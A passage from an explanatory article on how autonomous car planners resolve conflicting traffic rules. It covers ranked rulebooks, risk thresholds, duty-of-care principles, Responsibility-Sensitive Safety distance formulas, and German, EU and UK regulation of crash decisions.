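In a simpler case, a car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle, and the only way round it crosses a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses, assuming nobody is coming the other way.

The group then adds an oncoming vehicle, so the car will hit something whichever way it goes. They split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause. The car now stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, because it would be to blame for a crash on the wrong side of the road. According to the group, this ranking captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of blame in traffic.

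The researchers also gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. They limited the car's braking to 3.5 m/s², so at its speed of 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) it could not stop in time. They measured the violation by the car's expected speed at impact.

With a single collision rule, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake. With the rule about fault ranked first, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against traffic. The ranking by fault therefore made the planner choose the faster of two collisions. A simple calculation from the published figures puts the car's speed on impact at roughly 4 m/s, or 15 km/h. The ranking sets no limit on how much faster a collision may be if the car is not at fault.

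### Refining a rulebook without reversing it

A shared rulebook that leaves some priorities open is not yet precise enough for a planner. Censi and colleagues permit three operations that make it more specific:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that were incomparable, as in the obstacle example.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding them with positive weights, a·r₁ + b·r₂.
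- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Their theorem guarantees that if one outcome was strictly better than another before any of these operations, it still is afterwards. The operations can only break ties and settle pairs that were incomparable. A regulator could therefore publish a partial rulebook, and each manufacturer could complete it without contradicting it.

Adding a rule anywhere else has no such guarantee. In the obstacle example, suppose a city bans cars from the strip of road beyond the lane boundary and puts this ban above every other rule. Trajectories *c* and *d* then break the most important rule, so the blocked trajectory *a* now ranks above both, although it ranked below them before.

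The theorem limits the use of local rules. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook with regional additions, such as which side of the road to drive on. But the theorem requires a region to add that rule at the bottom, where it ranks below passenger comfort. The international version would therefore need a general rule from the start, such as "keep to the legal side", with a local setting for left or right.

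Aggregating rules also reintroduces weights. In another experiment, the car had to change lane close to a junction, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The group gave equal rank to two rules, one against changing lane too near the junction and one against sharp turns, and added them together with a constant weight on the turning rule. Changing that weight changed the car's path. A rulebook therefore prevents trade-offs between levels but allows them within a level, so a designer who puts every rule on one level and merges them ends up with an ordinary weighted cost function.

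### What a ranking offers

The strongest argument for rulebooks is that outsiders can check them. When a car crosses a solid line, an investigator can score the recorded trip and an alternative on each rule, then identify which rule made one rank above the other. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a pass/fail test. Its software first searches for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the least important rules and tries again, moving up the ranking until it finds a solution. A recorded trajectory fails if the software finds another that breaks the ranked rules less. The comparison is fair because the alternative must respect the vehicle's physical limits, such as its maximum braking.

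A ranking can also express judgements that a weighted sum cannot. In the voting model fitted to the Moral Machine data, enough cats could outweigh a human life. A rulebook with human safety at the top prevents this, however many cats there are. Censi and colleagues suggest learning other preferences from data, such as using local drivers' behaviour to set the minimum clearance a car should keep. They argue that even malicious data could not compromise safety as long as the safety rules rank higher.

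People can use a rulebook without first agreeing on everything. The group thinks that human safety belongs at the top and that all other priorities among groups of rules are open to discussion. It thinks public regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Manufacturers can decide whatever regulation leaves open.

Writing the rules is still a large task. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. The team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups and including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals. Manas and colleagues also describe encoding an entire traffic code as arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules.

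### When a tiny gain outweighs everything else

The main objection to a strict ranking is that a small difference on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Suppose clearance outranks lane keeping and the car should leave a gap of 1 metre beside a parked van. It can pass at 99 centimetres within its lane, or at exactly 1 metre by crossing into the next one. Under a strict ranking, the car must cross to gain one centimetre of clearance. It would also have to accept a ten-minute delay or any amount of discomfort for that centimetre, if the rules on delay and comfort ranked lower.

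The problem is worse for rules that depend on estimated probabilities, because two trajectories are unlikely to have exactly the same estimated risk of collision. If the top rule is to minimize that risk and the planner calculates it to six decimal places, there will almost never be a tie. In a rulebook with 15 rules, the other 14 would then almost never affect which trajectory the planner chooses.

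Keeling's argument against maximin also applies to a strict ranking with safety on top, because such a ranking forbids accepting even a tiny risk of death for a modest benefit. Defenders can reply that some exchanges ought to be forbidden, since no saving in travel time justifies running someone over. But the objection is about negligible losses on the higher-ranked rule, so a ranking needs some way to distinguish these from large losses like that one.

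The clearance rule partly solves this problem because its measure is zero for every gap wider than C₀. The rule therefore ranks all such gaps equally, and the car can use lower-ranked rules to choose among them. Recent work extends this approach to every rule.

### Risk-aware rulebooks

The original rulebook evaluates complete outcomes, including what everyone else did. An investigator can apply it after a trip, but a planner has to choose before it can observe how a pedestrian will react. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) addresses both this problem and the tiny-gain objection.

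For each trajectory τ, the method considers the possible reactions of other road users and their probabilities. This gives a range of possible violations of each rule. The designer then chooses a risk measure ρ, which turns the range into one number, and a threshold γ for what is acceptable. The new rule is

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0)

so every trajectory at or below the threshold scores zero. Wongpiromsarn writes that this prevents "over-optimization of higher-priority rules" and lets lower ones influence the choice.

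The risk measure can be something other than probability multiplied by harm, such as the average violation or the worst possible one. It can also be the value at risk, the level that the violation will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Another option is the conditional value at risk, the average violation in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Different rules in the same rulebook can use different measures.

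Wongpiromsarn works through an example in which a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step out, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. The most important rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and Wongpiromsarn measures violations of it by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last and are not ranked against each other.

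| Trajectory | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Violation if one does | Average violation | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently has the highest average violation. It makes a collision slightly less severe but ten times as likely. A planner that treated pedestrians as objects with fixed paths would miss this.

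The best trajectory depends on the risk measure and the threshold. If the designer uses the value at risk at 99.9% with a threshold of zero, the car carries on, because a 0.1% chance of collision is just acceptable. With a slightly stricter probability, it brakes hard, or moves over if the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 metre. If the designer uses the worst case with a threshold between 175 and 225, slowing gently is best. Each of the four trajectories is therefore best under some setting, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that none is best in general.

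Thresholds remove the tiny-gain problem for violations below the acceptable level, but not for those just above it. If the collision measure is the average violation and every other threshold is zero, a car with a collision threshold of 0.25 passes the pedestrians at full speed. With a threshold of 0.20, keeping speed exceeds the limit by 0.025, and avoiding this small excess outweighs all the disruption of an emergency stop. The designer can choose where the car's behavior changes, but has to justify a precise number for the threshold.

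Wongpiromsarn proves that a risk-aware rulebook is still a rulebook, so it cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If another trajectory does better on some rule, the chosen one must do better on a different rule that does not rank lower. An engineer can cite that second rule as the reason for the choice. The example illustrates the method with invented probabilities and does not test it. It also has no oncoming traffic, which makes moving over seem to have little downside. In the Romanian incident that inspired it, a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

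A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), presents an algorithm that searches for the best policy, meaning a way of driving described by a list of numbers. The algorithm takes the rules in order of importance. If any remaining policies stay within a rule's threshold, it keeps those and discards the rest. If none do, it looks for the policies that exceed the threshold by the least.

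To avoid checking every policy, the algorithm divides the possible policies into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each. It assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change from one policy to the next. If the risk at the centre is 0.30 and can change by at most 0.05 within the box, no policy in that box has a risk below 0.25. The algorithm can discard the box once it has found a policy with a risk of 0.20, provided that the threshold is below 0.20. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer could be from the best one. Wongpiromsarn applied it to an artificial problem with a known solution and to simulated motorway merging. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) deals with approximations intended to be fast enough for a moving car.

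### Comparing a ranking with human preferences

None of this shows whether people would agree with a given ranking. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tests this for one ranking as part of a benchmark for driving software. The paper begins with two real manoeuvres. In Austin, a Waymo car swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, putting collision avoidance above lane keeping. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

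The benchmark has 19 rules, which could be arranged in more than 10³⁵ ways. To make the choice manageable, the researchers sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. Users can change the order to suit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress can outrank the rules about which part of the road to use.

Chang and colleagues score a car's overall performance by adding a weight of 2^m for each rule it breaks, where m is the number of rules ranked below that rule. With four rules in a strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking here because the score records only whether the car broke each rule. If the score measured the size of each violation, and violations could be arbitrarily small, a small enough violation of the top rule would count for less than a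 large violation of a lower rule, whatever the weights.

Two simple driving programs were tested in 227 simulated scenarios, 27 of them based on Californian collision reports. The car broke at least one rule in 76.6% to 99.3% of runs, depending on the program and the type of scenario. These are not crash rates, because they include minor violations as well as collisions, and the testing software searched for conditions that would cause failures.

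To compare the ranking with human judgement, the researchers used the Reasonable Crowd data set, in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The ranking put safety-critical rules first, followed by rules about staying on the correct part of the road, rules that enhance safety (such as keeping clear of other vehicles), rules that make the car predictable, and precautions. The ranking agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for an earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree and 82.3% for the best statistical model trained on the data. The median annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time, so no model could be expected to come close to 100%.

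This is good evidence that a ranking written without the data can match people's choices about as well as a model trained on them. It is weaker evidence against the tiny-gain objection. Data limitations led the researchers to leave out progress and comfort, the two groups for which the objection is most pressing, so the test could not show whether people would accept a long delay for a slightly wider gap.

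Chang and colleagues then let the order of the groups vary between scenarios, but always kept safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to 85.1% when their algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when it could swap any two. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context. However, the four movable groups have only 24 possible orders, and the algorithm chose the best one for each scenario using the same human answers it was then scored on, so the score was almost certain to rise. It may be more telling that even the best order for each scenario did not match people's answers in about 14% of pairs.

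In one revised scenario, several pedestrians come very close to the car, and the original ranking favours an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to restore the clearance. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem and an abrupt manoeuvre would be hard to predict. The algorithm therefore ranked predictability above clearance in that scenario. The researchers suggest instead separating violations that the car causes from those that others cause, as Censi and colleagues had already done for collisions.

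The wording of the rules also affected the results. In one variant, the researchers changed how the software decides whether another vehicle is in front of the car or beside it. The preferred trajectory changed in only 23 pairs, but a different rule decided the comparison in 251. Two engineers could therefore agree on the ranking and on what the car should do, yet give an investigator different reasons for the car's choice.

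## Following the legal duty of care

Traffic law already sets some of the priorities that a rulebook's designer has to write down. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law that American states adapt, forbids stopping in a junction or on a crosswalk, except when a driver has to stop to avoid conflict with other traffic. An engineer can copy that priority into a planner. Some engineers and lawyers think the law provides such priorities for nearly every conflict a car will meet, so designers should follow it instead of inventing their own ethics.

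Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, argued in the talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* (2023) that society has already answered the question "How safe is safe enough?" through what it expects of human drivers. In the United States, those expectations centre on the duty of care. Under California's standard jury instructions, this duty requires drivers to keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, and to control their speed and movement.

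Gerdes and engineers at Ford set out the full argument in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). They treat traffic law and the court decisions that interpret it as a social contract, under which a driver owes certain duties to each person on the road but has no duty to bring about the best result for society as a whole. They also cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who argued in 2017 that law and ethics require almost the same things of a car because both are based on safety and efficiency. Courts have dealt with many apparent exceptions, such as running a red light to get an injured person to hospital.

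However, legislators wrote most of this law for people. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) contrasts two kinds of rule about brakes. Manufacturers must meet precise technical standards, while drivers have a vague duty to drive with due care and attention, which includes braking at the right moment. The software in a driverless car has to fulfil the driver's duty as well. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) considers the simplest solution, in which the vehicle "inherits" the driver's obligations. This works for a speed limit but gives an odd result for the rule against driving drunk, which could apply to a passenger who may have to take over, or could require the car to check that somebody on board is sober.

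### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes's earlier work gave traffic law a weaker role. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, matched consequentialism with a planner's cost function and deontology with its constraints. Their basic cost function covers only path and steering:

J = C₁ × (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) + C₂ × (|δ₂ − δ₁| + … + |δ_N − δ_(N−1)|)

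Here e is the car's distance from its desired path at each of N moments, and δ is the steering angle. If engineers raise C₂, the car steers more gently and strays further from the path.

This formula could include collisions, with a penalty a million times larger than that for a sharp turn. But Gerdes and Thornton point out that penalties of such different sizes make the calculation unstable, and the car may then steer erratically. Using a penalty also obscures the fact that nobody wants to trade a pedestrian's safety for smooth steering. They therefore make avoiding collisions a constraint, so the car avoids a collision whenever it physically can, however abrupt the manoeuvre.

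The constraint concerns collisions instead of injuries because a car can't predict injuries well from its sensor data. A laser scanner may not show how a person is standing or whether a cyclist wears a helmet. Gerdes and Thornton propose three rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless one of the first two rules requires it.

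When no trajectory satisfies every constraint, the planner replaces the constraints with very high penalties and searches for the violation with the smallest penalty. The car follows its duties until they conflict, then weighs them as a consequentialist would.

Gerdes and Thornton wanted to treat traffic laws as costs from the start, because human drivers do. Drivers roll through stop signs, slightly exceed speed limits and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked vehicles. The researchers simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. With hard constraints on the lane boundaries, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for everyone behind. With soft constraints, it passed on the left where the cost of crossing was low and no traffic was coming, or used the hard shoulder where the opposite lane was too dangerous.

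*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) continued this work. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with a real car on a blocked two-lane road with a double yellow line, where the car's behaviour depended on design choices. Thornton used a third tradition, virtue ethics, to help choose the weights on path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law. Gerdes and Thornton had suggested, for example, that an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians than other vehicles do.

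### When a car may break the traffic code

By 2022 Gerdes and his Ford colleagues wanted the car to obey explicit traffic rules almost without exception. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports that the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law. D'Amato and colleagues argue that "everyone else was speeding" is no legal defence for a human or a company. They also see a public benefit in obedience, because if cars reliably follow the traffic code, legislators can change how cars drive by changing the code.

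The exception comes from the legal defence of necessity, in which a defendant admits breaking a rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In a California case about reckless driving to a hospital, the judge wrote that no one has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In Florida, the defendant must have reasonably believed there was an emergency and must not have caused it intentionally. The threatened harm must have been real, imminent and significant, and greater than the harm done by breaking the law.

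Courts have also clarified individual rules. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court held that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. But such rulings apply only in the state where the court sits, and few traffic cases reach an appeal. Courts also sometimes apply a rule literally. A Florida court upheld a police stop because the driver had stopped more than 12 inches from the kerb.

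From this material D'Amato and colleagues derive four principles:

- Principle 0: The car keeps a strict duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: The car may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision if no lawful manoeuvre avoids it, obeying the rule would do greater harm, and breaking the rule breaches no duty to anyone else.
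- Principle 2A: In all other cases the car obeys explicit traffic rules.
- Principle 2B: Where a rule calls for judgement, as in "when safe to do so", the car chooses manoeuvres that help traffic move, provided that they pose no unreasonable risk.

To apply the principles, the planner draws three boundaries around the car. The car can respond to people beyond the outermost boundary without an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The middle boundary, the duty-of-care envelope, marks the smallest distance to another road user that satisfies the duty of care. This distance depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. The innermost boundary is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error, and the planner treats a predicted breach of it as an imminent collision.

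If someone is about to cross the innermost boundary, the planner works through these options until it finds a possible trajectory:

1. Avoid the collision, keep the proper distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but come too close to the person or object the car is about to hit.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, then return to lawful driving or a safe stop by the end of the trajectory.
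4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to reduce the impact.

The car may not at any step come too close to anybody who was not already part of the danger. This requirement distinguishes the scheme from a planner that minimises total harm.

### A blocked lane and a crash dilemma

If a van is double-parked beside a solid centre line and no collision is imminent, necessity does not apply, so whether an autonomous car may cross the line to pass depends on the wording of the local law. Some codes allow drivers to cross into the opposite lane to avoid an obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues say that the car may then classify the van as an obstruction under Principle 2B and pass it when this is reasonably safe. If the code bans crossing without exception, the car must stay behind the van under Principle 2A. The developer should then ask the regulator to change the rule, though a change would only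 help on later trips.

D'Amato and colleagues describe a crash dilemma in which a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. In their approach, if the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

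The same reasoning applies when a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of the car, with oncoming traffic on the left and a cyclist on the right. The car brakes in its lane and does not need to estimate whether swerving would do less harm.

The law is less clear about a motorcyclist who follows too closely and may hit the braking car. Florida courts presume that the rear driver is negligent in such a crash, which suggests that the motorcyclist has to bear the risk. But the court in *Tozier v. Jarvis* listed an unexpected stop by the front vehicle among the facts that can rebut this presumption.

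Gerdes defends the refusal to swerve on moral and practical grounds. In the interview with Stanford HAI, he asks why a car should avoid a bicycle by steering into another car whose driver was obeying the law. He adds that no system can reliably predict how people will react or what a particular impact will do to them. A manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would also probably face significant liability.

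The drawback is that the car may never commit a minor breach to prevent a major harm. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as a harm, regardless of its severity. Their principles therefore forbid the car from clipping an oncoming van's mirror to avoid hitting the pedestrian. They also forbid passing the van without touching it if the gap would be smaller than the duty of care requires. A planner that compared expected injuries would accept either manoeuvre.

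The paper is unclear about property. Its general rule forbids the planner to bring other people "and/or objects" into the duty-of-care envelope, so the car could not scrape an empty parked car to spare the pedestrian. The requirements for an imminent collision mention only road users, so they would apparently allow it. A human driver would hardly hesitate to scrape the parked car, but an engineer needs a clear answer before writing the code.

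### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Setting the size of the duty-of-care envelope requires calculating safe distances in metres. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) presented a well-known method for doing this, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

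They start from the fact that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them steers into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

They want to prove this mathematically because test driving would take too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If society expects a machine to be a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars meet that standard, and would have to start again after changing the planning software.

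RSS formalises five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, RSS calculates the gap that a car needs in the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time, then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

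d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a_acc is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake at a rate of at least b_min, and the front car at b_max or less. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

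For illustration, let both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 1 second, a_acc of 2 m/s², b_min of 4 m/s² and b_max of 8 m/s². Then

d = 13.9 + 1.0 + 31.6 − 12.1 = 34.4 metres

With a response time of half a second, the gap falls to about 23 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be about 46 metres.

Under RSS, when the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may not accelerate at more than a_acc during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which starts from a safe gap and always responds this way never hits the one in front, because each response either restores the safe gap or stops the car before they touch. The planner can work out the response to each nearby vehicle separately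 and apply the strictest, which greatly reduces the calculation needed.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the rear car may hit it without having broken any RSS rule. Setting b_max very high makes such a crash unlikely but requires gaps so large that traffic no longer flows normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

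Once regulators have done so, software can enforce the result directly. Manas and colleagues point out that any rule written as an inequality, such as a minimum following distance, can serve as a constraint in a planner. But RSS does not resolve every conflict of duties. D'Amato and colleagues note that it does not specifically address cases where obeying the traffic code would injure someone. Gerdes adds that an RSS car facing an unavoidable collision will still do something, whether or not anyone designed that behaviour.

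### Where "reasonable" still needs a number

D'Amato and colleagues consider the RSS following distance considerably larger than the law requires, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it to guarantee no collisions. They warn that too large an envelope can take away the car's chance to escape.

A second RSS formula, for vehicles driving towards each other, shows how much can depend on this. It adds up the distances that both vehicles cover while responding and braking. Suppose a car can miss a pedestrian by swerving into the opposite lane and back, without coming closer than 60 metres to an oncoming van. Both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, respond within half a second and accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before braking, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². If engineers assume that the van's driver will brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 49 metres and the car may swerve. If they assume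 gentle braking at 3 m/s², the safe distance is about 67 metres. Swerving would then breach the duty owed to the van's driver, so the car must stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian.

These values are invented, but the principles require somebody to choose real ones. Although the principles rule out comparing the pedestrian's injuries with the risk to the van's driver, engineers make a similar comparison when they decide how much space the van's driver can reasonably expect.

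The double-parked van raises the same problem in ordinary traffic. If the car needs 6 seconds in the opposite lane at 30 km/h, it covers 50 metres while an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 83. Leaving 2 seconds before the two cars would meet adds 44 metres, and leaving 4 seconds adds 89. If the oncoming car is 200 metres away, the planner pulls out with a 2-second margin, which requires 178 metres in total, but waits with a 4-second margin, which requires 222. Either choice could satisfy a code that uses the words "when safe".

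For *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) gave 16 people from the car industry a case in which a car is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a road with a 25 mph limit. A pedestrian stands at the edge and has a 20% chance of stepping out. The participants also received California's crosswalk law, stopping distances and injury curves. At the speed limit, the car can stop with gentle braking of about 2 m/s². If it waits another second to brake, it will need about 3.2 m/s². The law requires the driver to take care but does not specify whether a 20% chance is high enough to slow down for.

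Supporters of the legal approach differ on who should define reasonable conduct. D'Amato and colleagues think courts should judge programmers' choices by the standard of reasonableness they apply to human drivers. Prakken suggests that industry standards could define reasonable conduct for automated vehicles, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer regulation. All three options would work, but they leave the decision to courts, industry and regulators respectively. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) instead use human reasons, including people's values and intentions, as the standard in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They argue that researchers have neglected routine decisions, such as overtaking cyclists, in favour of rare crashes.

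### What official bodies require

Germany produced the most detailed early guidance, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, which a commission appointed by the transport minister published in June 2017. iMOVE, an Australian transport research organisation, summarises its main rules. A car must damage property rather than injure a person. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by features such as age, gender or physical condition. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, although it thought programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general could be justifiable. It added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which is close to Principle 0.

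These rules are only advisory, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Guidance notes on automated driving published*. On 23 August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to the firm's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law is binding. The government proposed it in the bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* to move driverless vehicles from testing to regular operation. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires these vehicles to have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law does not specify whether the car may swerve towards one person to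 save several.

The same section covers the blocked lane. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. It then suggests possible manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who can approve one remotely. D'Amato and colleagues would also let a person interpret an ambiguous rule and recommend a manoeuvre, but they would leave the car waiting where the rule is explicit.

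Few companies have had to apply these rules at scale so far. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that a commercial service needs approval for the vehicle and its operating area, registration for road use, and a passenger transport permit. Most German projects are still trials. Waymo announced in September 2026 that it would begin test drives in Munich and aimed to open a commercial service towards the end of 2027.

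*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by an independent expert group for the European Commission, recommends handling dilemmas through shared principles of risk distribution and reducing the unequal danger that vulnerable road users face. It also recommends that authorities consider when a car might justifiably break a traffic rule. These recommendations are not binding, but the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, is binding and adopts part of the German approach. It bans weighing lives by personal characteristics and forbids manufacturers from prioritising occupants' lives over those of people outside the vehicle.

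After a UK government policy paper proposed features for a new safety framework, Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act requires ministers to prepare safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This requirement is binding, but it describes a level of performance and does not rank the car's duties. The government began collecting evidence for the principles in 2025. In the same year, Switzerland issued a binding ordinance that requires automated systems to have functions for avoiding accidents.

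In 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked manufacturers to explain voluntarily how they had dealt with conflicts between values. According to Millar and colleagues, some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that they had no established method for doing this. The agency dropped the request a year later.

### Should people who break a rule get less protection?

Most of these official texts forbid weighing people's safety by their personal characteristics, but they give less guidance on whether conduct should count. A car might reasonably give less weight to the safety of a pedestrian who crosses against a red light than to that of a cyclist who has obeyed every rule.

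The philosopher Antti Kauppinen gives a moral basis for such a difference in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021). He argues that a person can become liable to harm, meaning that it is fairer for them than for others to bear a risk. This happens when they voluntarily do something that foreseeably endangers others despite having a reasonable alternative. Minimising total harm is then no longer the right aim, because it can move the danger from the person who created it to someone else.

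Kauppinen's argument also applies to people who have broken no rule. Passengers choose to travel in a machine that can kill, and many could have travelled another way. He concludes that they usually bear some liability and that, other things being equal, the car should therefore shift risk from bystanders to them. If cars cannot take account of the facts that determine liability, he sees a moral reason to restrict them or not to introduce them.

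In *Submission to NTC*, a private submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, Haines (2019) also makes fault central but defines it by what the car can observe. The party at fault is whoever or whatever illegally crosses the car's path, so a person pushed into the road would count as at fault. Haines concedes that the ultimate fault may lie with someone else or with an "act of God".

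Counting a rule-breaker's risk at a small discount in crash calculations is unlikely to deter rule-breaking. Deterrence is a separate reason to consider such a discount, because if pedestrians learn that driverless cars always give way, some will step out whenever they like, and traffic may slow severely. Suppose a pedestrian who broke a rule faces a risk of 0.30 if the car brakes, and the planner counts it at 70%, or 0.21. The discount changes a choice between braking and swerving into a cyclist only if the cyclist's risk from the swerve is between 0.21 and 0.30. Pedestrians cannot know when the cyclist's risk is in that range, and anyone prepared to step in front of a moving car has already ignored a greater danger. Fines or barriers would address the behaviour more directly.

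Children raise a harder objection, since a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road has broken a rule but is not to blame in the way an adult would be. A designer could exempt children, but the car would then have to judge people's ages and protect them differently as a result, which is hard to reconcile with the German and European bans on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Giving rule-breakers the same protection as everyone else avoids this problem.

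People who run into the road to escape an attacker or a fire have a good reason to break the rule. In many places they could plead necessity, the defence D'Amato and colleagues rely on when the car crosses a double yellow line. The planner has access to the car's reason for crossing a line, but the sensors may detect only that a pedestrian is somewhere pedestrians shouldn't be, not why.

The Stanford and Ford principles avoid some of these difficulties because they do not discount anyone's safety. The car must use its full braking and steering to spare a person who ran a red light, as it would for anyone else. Geisslinger's responsibility term, by contrast, can reduce how much the planner does to spare that person when sparing them would put others at risk.

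Gerdes describes his approach as resolving the conflict with the person who created it, but the written requirements apply to anyone the car is about to hit. D'Amato and colleagues explicitly include cases in which the car failed to keep its distance. If the car notices a lawfully crossing pedestrian too late, it still may not swerve too close to an oncoming van. The innocent pedestrian then bears the result of the car's mistake, because the rule protects people who are not yet in danger, regardless of who is at fault.

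## Do crash dilemmas matter for design?

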